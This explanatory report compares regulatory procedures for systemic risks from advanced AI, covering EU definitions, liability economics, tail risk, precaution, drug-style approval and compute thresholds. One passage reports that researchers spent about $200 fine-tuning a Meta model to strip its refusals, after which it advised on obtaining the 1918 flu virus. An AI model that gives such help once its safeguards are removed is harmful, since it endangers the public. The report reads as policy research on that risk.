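# Regulatory procedures for systemic risks from advanced AI, and whether they transfer between fields

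## What makes a risk systemic, and what is a regulatory procedure?

A regulatory procedure is the series of steps by which a public authority gathers evidence about a risky product or activity, decides what to do about it, and later revisits the decision. Examples include clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, the certification of aircraft types, nuclear licensing and bank inspections. Most of these procedures developed in response to harms that affect particular people in particular places. In the 2020s governments began to write procedures for advanced AI too, and the European Union did so partly to manage what it calls "systemic risk", a term from banking. Whether a procedure that works for drugs or aircraft would also work for AI depends a good deal on the kind of harm it is meant to address.

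A local risk is one whose harm stays with identifiable people or places and does not make other failures more likely. For example, if a manufacturer ships insulin pumps with a bad valve, some patients will get the wrong dose, and a few may die. Only people who wear the pump are harmed, doctors can trace the harm to the device, and the fault does not make ventilators in other hospitals fail.

Now suppose the fault lies in a general-purpose AI model, a single model that can do many kinds of task and that other firms build into their products. Thousands of organisations depend on it. A bank uses it to sift loan applications, a recruiter to rank CVs, and a hospital to summarise patients' notes. They all have the flaw at once, though none of them introduced it and few could find it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe how biased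 output from one leading model could affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, because hundreds of applications are built on it. An applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects would normally try another, but that doesn't help if the second bank runs the same model.

The flawed model poses a systemic risk, which is a risk of harm to a large part of a connected system through shared causes or failures that spread. The type of technology does not determine whether a risk is systemic. An AI tool that only one clinic uses poses a local risk, while insulin pumps that all get their software from one update server could pose a systemic one.

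### Shared causes, spread and surprise

Finance has the longest history of studying systemic risk. After the 2008 crash, the G20 governments asked how to tell which parts of the financial system matter to the whole. In response, the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) proposed three criteria: size, substitutability (whether others could provide the same service if one provider failed) and interconnectedness.

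The same report describes two ways that financial institutions can get into trouble together. Distress can spread from one bank to others, for instance because they have lent to each other. A cluster of small institutions can also matter as much as a large one if they all get into difficulty at the same time. This can happen even if they have no dealings with one another, for instance because they hold the same bad mortgages. A flaw in a widely used AI model works mostly in this second way, at least at first.

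In either case, the firm that takes the risk does not bear all of it. It has reason to manage its own balance of risk and return, but much less reason to care how its failure would affect everyone else.

Scale matters too, though adding up individual injuries can understate it. Hacker and colleagues argue that some harms are collective. A chatbot that gets one person's birthday wrong makes a small error, but if plausible falsehoods reach most of the public, people may stop trusting sources of information, including evidence in court. Irreversibility is another of their criteria, but it seems to make a systemic risk worse without being a requirement, since power cuts can be systemic even though they are temporary.

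Systemic harm is harder to predict than local harm because it depends on the state of the whole system. In a weak economy, the failure of even a fairly unimportant firm can cause a general loss of confidence, which is why IMF, BIS and FSB staff warned against permanently sorting institutions into "systemic" and "non-systemic". Systemic harm can also develop gradually. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes both a blackout in an AI-run electricity grid and the slow growth of political polarisation on social media.

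### One term in three bodies of law

European law uses "systemic risk" in at least three ways, and they overlap only in part.

In finance, "systemic risk" has a fairly precise meaning. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the real economy and the EU's internal market. Both the disruption and the potential for wider damage are required. Under the similar definition in the 2009 report, a collapse in house prices that made millions of people poorer would not be a systemic event unless it also disrupted some financial service, for example by weakening banks until they cut their lending.

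The EU's AI Act of 2024 ties systemic risk to technical capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, point 65, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread through the chain of firms that build on the model. "High-impact" capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the definition applies to frontier models, the ones at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

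Whether a risk counts as systemic depends heavily on how the word "specific" is read. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a looser text, but they conclude that a risk probably qualifies only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. Help with building biological weapons could meet that test. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence, fit it poorly because they tend to become rarer as models improve. One study the paper cites found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, both now old models. One could still argue that a better model's rare falsehoods do more damage because they are more convincing, but Hacker and colleagues think this argument leaves little room for treating hallucinations as a systemic risk.

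The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, does not define systemic risk. It applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and lists the risks they must assess: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on elections, civic debate and public security, and harm to public health, minors and well-being.

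These definitions cover different cases. A large search engine whose AI summaries give voters the wrong polling rules falls under the DSA, but only doubtfully under the AI Act's definition. Older image models that "undress" people in photographs fall outside the AI Act's definition because they are not frontier models, but the DSA can apply to the pictures once a very large platform spreads them. A frontier model that could help weapon-makers, but that its developer supplies only to business customers outside any platform, meets the AI Act's definition and falls outside the DSA. None of these cases is systemic in the financial sense unless credit or payments stop flowing. A hundred small credit-scoring models that share one flaw in their training data could together worry a financial regulator, even though none of them is close to the frontier.

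On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while most people know ChatGPT as a chatbot, often used without web search. It is unsettled how far the DSA's duties apply to the chat function. They might apply if it counts as a "related system" of the search engine.

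Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to stop tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to place duties only on those models, such as sparing small firms or setting a clear threshold, but they object to building that choice into the definition of systemic risk. Their objection seems right. However, their own framework is so broad that it includes discrimination, hallucinations and carbon emissions. The label "systemic" then gives a regulator little help in choosing what to do, and it is more useful to know the mechanism, whether a shared cause or a spreading failure.

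### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that people usually sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations between actors, even if no one misuses it and nothing malfunctions.

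Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army fast and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains themselves could have passed every safety inspection. The AI example concerns nuclear deterrence. If AI made it much easier to track a country's missiles and submarines, that country might fear losing its ability to strike back and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, possibly starting a war in which no AI system was used.

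Incentives and technology can shape each other. When an Uber test car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with structural causes, so the categories overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

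"Systemic" and "structural" are easy to confuse with each other, and with "global" and "catastrophic". They are separate properties:

- A power failure that stops one city's hospitals, trains and card payments is systemic without being global. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the AI Act's preamble, accordingly includes chain reactions that reach no further than a city, a community or one field of activity.
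- A mild rash from a drug on sale in every country is global, and neither systemic nor catastrophic.
- The Uber crash had structural causes and local harm.
- A coding error in a model that thousands of firms use is systemic but not structural. Nobody's incentives changed; something broke.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) suggests using "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of humanity, with recovery still possible. It sensibly treats severity separately from cause, but it also uses "systemic" for harms such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe would see structural mechanisms. Writers in this field do not agree on their terms, so it helps to check what each of them means.

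### Procedures and standards

A standard sets how safe something has to be, while a procedure sets who tests it, what they must show, who decides, and when somebody checks again. For example, a standard might require a car to stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 40 metres, and a procedure might require an independent laboratory to test the brakes before sale and again every year. A government could keep that procedure while changing 40 metres to 35, or use it for lifts.

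Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is mostly procedural. The largest platforms must assess their systemic risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article sets no numerical limit for false information about an election.

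The distinction matters because the debate about borrowing from other fields is mainly about procedures. Some people want AI developers to run trials and wait for a regulator's decision, as drug companies must, without applying drug-specific standards such as safe doses to AI models.

Under approval regulation, a firm has to run tests and may not take the next step, usually release, until the regulator has accepted the results. Review is looser, because the regulator or outside party examining a product or firm may not have the power to stop anything. A reviewer without that power can still publish its findings or pass them to someone who has it. Monitoring means continuing to collect evidence after the first decision, through inspections, audits, measurements or incident reports. The European Systemic Risk Board's work is almost entirely monitoring. It gathers data on the EU's financial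 system, issues warnings and recommendations, and checks whether anyone acted on them.

Regulators can act before or after harm occurs. Approval is always meant to come before harm, while fines, recalls and compensation come after it, although fear of them may make a firm careful in advance. Monitoring can lead to action at either point, since an incident report may describe a near miss or a disaster, so a regulator can act after release but still before harm. Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that oversight should begin during research and development, because some of the possible harms are very large and nobody can yet estimate them well. (By "systemic regulation" they mean regulating AI as a technology instead of use by use, which is another sense of "systemic".) The drawback of acting early is that the regulator has less evidence and may hold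 back something useful.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company plans to train a frontier model called Larkspur. Before training starts, there is no model to test. A regulator could still require approval, but it would have to judge the company's security, plans and record. Once training begins, monitoring becomes possible, for example by testing copies of the partly trained model that the company saves at intervals.

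Once Larkspur works, the company's staff begin to use it, perhaps to write software or run experiments. Even before any customer uses it, a thief could copy it, or it could damage the systems that staff have connected it to. Procedures built around the moment of sale tend to miss this stage. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A passage of the preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu also exempts purely internal uses from the ordinary duties if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it treats models with systemic risk separately. Yet according to Recital 110, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life. A review during internal use could check what the staff allow Larkspur to do and who would notice if it went wrong.

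The next stage is the decision to release the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, a law firm's copy of another part of the preamble, calls for model evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Approval would have the most force at this stage, because the model can now be tested and no outsider depends on it yet.

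Larkspur needs monitoring after release because users will try things that no tester thought of. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* says that if something goes badly wrong, the developer of a model with systemic risk should track the incident and report it to the authorities without undue delay, along with possible corrections.

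But by then, the bank, the recruiter and the hospital may all have built Larkspur into their work. Withdrawing it could stop thousands of services at once, and if no other model can replace it, the withdrawal would itself be a systemic event. Withdrawing a faulty insulin pump is less disruptive because, although it is hard on the patients who wear it, they can usually get another.

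## Why do procedures made for local harm fail against systemic risk?

Most regulators examine one product or one firm at a time, which works well only when the risks are separate. Suppose a thousand firms use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $10 million. In the independent case, each firm runs its own model, and a failure at one firm doesn't change the others' chance of failing. In the shared case, all thousand run Larkspur, the imaginary frontier model from the previous section, and they fail only when Larkspur does, all at the same time.

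In the independent case, about ten firms fail each year, give or take three, causing about $100 million in damage. In the shared case, the average loss is the same, but each year there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss.

| | Independent case | Shared case |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation of yearly cost | about $31 million | about $1 billion |
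| Chance of a year without failures | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of a year costing over $200 million | about 1 in 700 | 1 in 100 |

An inspector who visits the firms one by one cannot tell the two cases apart. Each firm's file shows a 1% chance of losing $10 million, or an average loss of $100,000 a year. Suppose a firm passes if its average loss is below $150,000 a year and it is insured for one failure. All thousand firms pass in both cases, and no file contains a mistake. An insurer with $200 million in reserve could pay the claims in almost any year of the independent case, but in the shared case it could pay only 2% of the claims when all the firms failed together. To notice this, the inspector would have to ask each firm whose model it uses and compare the answers.

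The two cases have the same average loss only if a thousand failures together do exactly a thousand times the damage of one. When every lender fails at once, customers have no other lender to turn to, so $10 billion probably understates the loss, and the regulator has reason to care which case it faces.

The two cases also differ in what the regulator can learn. In the independent case, each year of records covers a thousand separate trials. After ten years the regulator has seen about a hundred failures and knows the yearly risk to within about a tenth of a percentage point. It can also try a new rule on half the firms. If the rule halves the risk, ten years will bring about 25 failures in that half and 50 in the other, a difference large enough to detect.

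In the shared case, a thousand firms provide only one trial a year. There is an 82% chance that twenty years will pass without a failure, but by the usual 95% standard, that record is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 14%. People may still take the clean record as a sign that the rules are working. Tests before release can supply some of the missing evidence, but they may also miss a rare failure.

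### Liability or regulation?

For many harms, having to compensate victims makes people careful enough that no official needs to check anything in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four things that determine whether this kind of liability works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

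A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), includes both a firm's ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit in one model. A firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If an accident does harm *h*, society is best off when the firm minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, will minimise *x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)*. It acts as if an accident did harm of only *q·min(h, y)*, the amount it expects to pay if one happens.

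Suppose Larkspur's developer has $2 billion and its victims would sue half the time. The developer will then treat the $10 billion failure as a $1 billion failure. Removing a 1% yearly risk of that failure is worth $100 million a year to society but only $10 million to the developer, so the developer won't buy a fix that costs $30 million a year, even though society would benefit well beyond that cost. In the independent case, a firm with $10 million in assets would weigh the harm correctly if its victims were sure to sue.

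The leading AI developers are much richer than this. An opinion piece that Common Dreams published in autumn 2026 cites a reported valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A company of that size could presumably pay for a $10 billion failure, but its valuation isn't cash and could collapse just when the victims made their claims. Suppliers would be claiming too, since the same article cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Lawyers call an injurer who can't pay in full "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) observes that this can be true of firms as well as individuals. The Common Dreams article argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can make up for the harm afterwards, which it can't after an existential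 catastrophe.

A government could instead charge the developer for the risk each year. For a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion loss, the charge would be $100 million a year, which the developer could afford even if it could never pay the $10 billion. But someone would have to know that the risk was 1%, and in the shared case there is almost no way to find out.

Shavell noted that victims may not sue when harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source, and AI harm can be both. If a bank wrongly turns someone down, that person may never learn that Larkspur was involved, and may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Group actions would help with small claims but not with finding the cause. A large enough catastrophe might also stop the courts from functioning.

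Firms tend to understand their own risks better than officials do, which is normally a reason to prefer liability to regulation. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell firms apart, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. This problem is smaller when firms are alike. It may also be smaller when there are only a handful of frontier developers and a regulator can study each of them.

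Knowledge of a shared cause is a special case. Shavell extended the model to include a factor, known only to the regulator, that affects how much harm every firm might do. If firms underestimate this factor, they take too little care, and the regulator can correct this by raising the standard. In the Larkspur example, no customer knows how many others depend on the AI model. A regulator could know this only if it collected the information. The developer will probably still know more than the regulator about the AI model's inner workings and capabilities.

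Administrative cost may favour liability over regulation for rare events, because courts act only after something goes wrong. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that this makes courts better suited to very unlikely harms, although it also says that regulation may be needed when firms are too poor to pay damages. In Larkspur's case, regulation need not be very costly, since reviewing one developer takes less work than reviewing a thousand customers.

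Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Catastrophic AI harm looks more like those hazards. His model also allows for using both when liability is only somewhat weakened. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier firms to exceed it, but liability adds nothing to regulation when it is very weak.

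But a regulator may also do badly where liability fails. The regulator in Shavell's model at least knows the average harm, whereas nobody knows the average harm from an AI catastrophe.

### Losses with no known ceiling

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Analysts usually leave out the most extreme outcomes, which are often so improbable that they barely affect the total. But leaving them out distorts the total when the losses have a heavy (or "fat") tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger.

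Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how heavy tails can arise from ignorance. Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve, but an economist has to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Once the economist allows for all the widths the curve might have, its middle looks much as before, but the extremes become far more probable. More data improve the estimate of the middle but never settle how probable the extremes are, because disasters worse than any on record are not in the data.

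In Martin Weitzman's model, as a disaster gets bigger, its probability shrinks polynomially, while the value of one more unit of consumption to the survivors grows exponentially. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption has no upper limit. Taken literally, this result, known as the "dismal theorem", means that society should give up almost anything now to insure against the worst disasters.

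Weitzman did not take the infinity literally and removed it by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depends on that value. In his example, a society that values its survival at 1,000 times its current consumption would give up 83% of that consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. It would give up 33% if the value were 100 times consumption, and about 5% if it were ten times. Nobody has good evidence for any of these values. Weitzman (2011) later described himself as far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

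The problem doesn't arise when the possible damage has a known limit. An analyst studying faulty insulin pumps doesn't need to consider outcomes as severe as the collapse of civilisation, and the firms in the thousand-firm example can lose at most $10 billion. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes with no known limit, although at the time he found climate change much more worrying than the rest.

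The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision, and real societies don't behave that way. Another is that the tail is very heavy. Nordhaus studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found a tail too thin for the theorem to apply, unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

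But these data may give little reassurance about systemic risk, because a country whose economy collapsed could usually still trade with other countries and get help from them. In that respect, the 188 countries are more like the independent case than the shared one.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem includes no policies. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they are no reason to prefer one policy to another. Similarly, a review of AI models deserves credit only for the catastrophes it could prevent. But Nordhaus did not dismiss tail events, and he listed earthquakes, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement" among the reasons to pay attention to them.

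Rare losses can matter a great deal even when they are finite, so a regulator does not have to settle whether any loss is infinite. Suppose it ignores every event that it expects less than once in fifty years. In the independent case this changes almost nothing, but in the shared case it leaves out the entire $100 million average loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) suggests a better rule: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a 1% chance of losing $10 million is just small enough to ignore, then a regulator can ignore a $10 billion loss only if its chance is 1 in 100,000 or less.

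Political systems may find such a rule hard to follow. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, says that societies can learn from experience to overcome a "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Rare catastrophes provide no such experience, and Wiener argues that people misjudge and mismanage them. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, suggests that rare dangers worry experts more than the public, while familiar ones tend to worry the public more. He bases the case for early precaution on the inability to learn from rare catastrophes rather than on uncertainty in general. The distinction is useful because nearly every new product is uncertain, but most fail often enough, and mildly enough, for regulators to learn from the failures.

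### The case against precaution

One way to act without knowing the probabilities is to follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A piece in Lawfare recommends this for AI because a precautionary rule can be better than waiting to quantify the costs and benefits. Arbel and colleagues also favour precaution, though they accept that the benefits of AI could be enormous.

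The legal scholar Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation. In the example of the thousand firms, a regulator that looked only at the worst case would spend $5 billion every year to prevent the $10 billion failure, because losing $5 billion is better than losing $10 billion. The $5 billion is fifty times the average yearly loss. Sunstein describes four conditions under which maximin is attractive. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but then ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend removing them anyway.

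The harder case is "Knightian uncertainty", in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* says that this uncertainty is real and may affect AI. It also says that maximin is tempting in such cases but has serious problems.

Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle*, a Cato Institute essay, raises the more basic objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. If a regulator holds back a corrected version of Larkspur for another year of checks, a thousand firms will keep using the flawed one. Wiener similarly warns that careless precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another.

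Delay also costs money. Suppose each of the thousand firms gains $1 million a year from Larkspur, and that a six-month review before release would halve the risk of failure. The review would cost $500 million in lost benefits and then save an average of $50 million a year, so it would take ten years to pay for itself. By then the firms would probably have replaced Larkspur. On these numbers the review is a mistake, even though the risk is systemic. But if the failure would cost $1 trillion, the same review would pay for itself in about five weeks. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is and how much the review would reduce its probability, which are the things people know least about.

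Another objection is that most AI harm isn't catastrophic and doesn't come from the technology itself. In 2023 a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, listed nine kinds of concern, including errors, bias, privacy and environmental costs as well as existential risk. According to the committee's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, regulation works best when it matches the problem, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, a tax on energy-hungry computing might reduce pollution but would also make testing models for errors more expensive. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) concludes that case-based rules for particular applications will probably manage the risks of large language models better than general rules.

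The argument for regulating AI sector by sector is strong for most of what AI does. A bank supervisor understands lending, and if a bank's model discriminates, the supervisor can act against the bank without knowing anything about frontier AI. The rules can also differ between a hospital and a recruiter, where the same error has very different results.

Regulation by sector is weak when a shared cause may lie outside every sector. If Larkspur fails, the bank supervisor sees trouble at banks and the hospital inspector sees trouble at hospitals, and they may not share what they have seen for some time. Some misuse belongs to no sector. Arbel and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which MIT researchers asked a model made by Meta how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The model refused, but after the researchers spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, it gave step-by-step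 advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but no bank supervisor or hospital inspector would have been in a position to notice this misuse.

### Which features decide the matter

A shared cause is the easiest feature to look for, since a regulator can ask firms what they depend on. But a shared cause alone doesn't justify much regulation. If a thousand firms use the same email service and it goes down for an hour every few months, contracts and liability can deal with the harm, because everyone learns from the failures and the provider can afford to compensate its customers.

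Rarity alone does not make procedures for local harm fail. If a failure is rare but victims can trace it to its source and someone can pay for the damage, the threat of a lawsuit still gives the developer a reason to be careful, even if the regulator has learned nothing from earlier failures.

The case for acting before harm occurs is strongest when a failure would hurt many people at once, cause more damage than the injurer could pay for, and happen too rarely for anyone to learn from it. Neither the courts nor experience will then correct a mistake in time. The case is stronger still if the harm is hard to trace or the damage has no known limit, though without a known limit, cost-benefit analysis can't determine exactly how much precaution is justified. A regulator must also be able to reduce the risk in advance, at a cost lower than the benefits that would be lost by not acting.

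These features belong to particular risks, so one model can pose both local and systemic risks. Larkspur might give a few bank customers wrong answers about their fees, and it might also help somebody make a biological weapon. The bank's supervisor can handle the wrong answers, but its procedure would be no use against the weapon. A six-month review before release would be far out of proportion to the errors about fees.

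## When does approval before release work?

People who want governments to license frontier models usually point to medicines. In the United States, no company may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its evidence that the drug is safe and effective.

The FDA gradually gained the power to review drugs before sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) recounts that a 1906 law let federal officials inspect drugs and remove bad ones only once they were on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained a poison used in antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI. Congress responded in 1938 by making firms submit evidence of safety before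 sale, though the FDA had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

A firm now begins by testing a new molecule on animals. Before giving it to people, the firm needs the FDA's permission to study it as an "Investigational New Drug". Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in people who do. The firm then submits a new drug application, a huge dossier that includes its trial results and manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether the drug may go on sale. After approval, the FDA can still order more trials (which firms often leave unfinished), change the label or withdraw the drug.

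### Why a veto makes firms test more

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation gets its force from linking two common regulatory powers, requiring tests and keeping products off the market. They draw on a 2007 model by Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting, in which a firm initially knows more about its product than the regulator does, but the regulator sees every experiment. The regulator also wants stronger evidence than the firm would need if it could launch without approval, so the firm runs experiments it would otherwise skip.

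Suppose a firm thinks there is an 80% chance that its drug is safe and would sell it on that basis, but the regulator requires 97%. A safe drug passes a trial 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. One pass raises the chance that the drug is safe to about 95%, and a second raises it to about 99%, so the firm has to run two trials when it would otherwise have run none.

The veto may also discourage bad applications. In this example, a safe drug passes both trials 81% of the time and an unsafe one 4% of the time, so a firm that suspects its drug is unsafe has little reason to pay for the trials.

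Drug firms also have to think about their next application. Patents make the newest drugs the most profitable, so even a rich firm depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator can make those approvals more likely and faster. AI developers would probably feel this pressure even more because they replace their models so often. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 seven weeks later.

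Approval before release works only if the regulator can say what the product is and who is responsible for it, measure its risks, observe its testing and development, and stop firms from bypassing the procedure. Carpenter and Ezell suggested in 2024 that frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions but could later.

Frontier developers are much easier for a regulator to keep track of than everyone who modifies a model after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States, few enough for a regulator to know each of them well.

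### What would the regulator approve?

Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so the regulator can combine results from thousands of people. But Larkspur, the imaginary frontier model from the earlier sections, would not stay the same. Its developer might retrain it, a bank might fine-tune it on its own data, and a hospital might connect it to other software. Any of these changes could alter the risk, so a law has to specify which ones create a new product that needs its own approval.

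Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation in training as the initial test for which models to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and *Certified Safe* proposes using a compute threshold to bring models into its approval process at that stage.

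But compute has become a poor guide to capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), these models include some that advanced the frontier, and the count covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov noted in the discussion that the largest Claude models may still have taken more.

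California's threshold therefore misses most of a leading developer's releases for the year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover more of them, but Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many. A model below California's threshold could have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the EU's threshold, or 9 × 10²⁴, which is just below it.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOPs for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, its co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss capable models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The change would help for a while, but if training methods keep improving, the threshold will have to keep falling, and each time it will cover more weak models from less efficient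 developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had anticipated the problem. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It was a new kind of model that uses computing power to reason after a user asks a question, and a count of training operations leaves out that computing. A lawmaker would also have to decide whether the count includes failed training runs that the developer restarts, or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

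Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan replied that later training can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

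A capability threshold addresses the danger more directly. Developers already use such thresholds in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. But nobody can apply the threshold until there is a model to test, so it can't determine who needs permission to start training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that it gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

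Capability is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale measures it in equal steps, the way a thermometer measures temperature. A regulator wouldn't need such a scale if it only needed to know whether a model could do one dangerous thing. But to show that a model can't do it, testers need tasks that the model fails, and these are running out, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

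Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample legal wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it ships. A company rule can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a disloyal employee, a stolen training method, or two models that look harmless but are dangerous in combination.

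The table shows how the four thresholds would apply to three imaginary cases.

| Case | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) | Capability threshold | Company threshold ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer trains Larkspur with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Not covered | Covered if a test finds the danger | Covered |
| A start-up removes the safeguards from an open model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if somebody tests it | Not covered |
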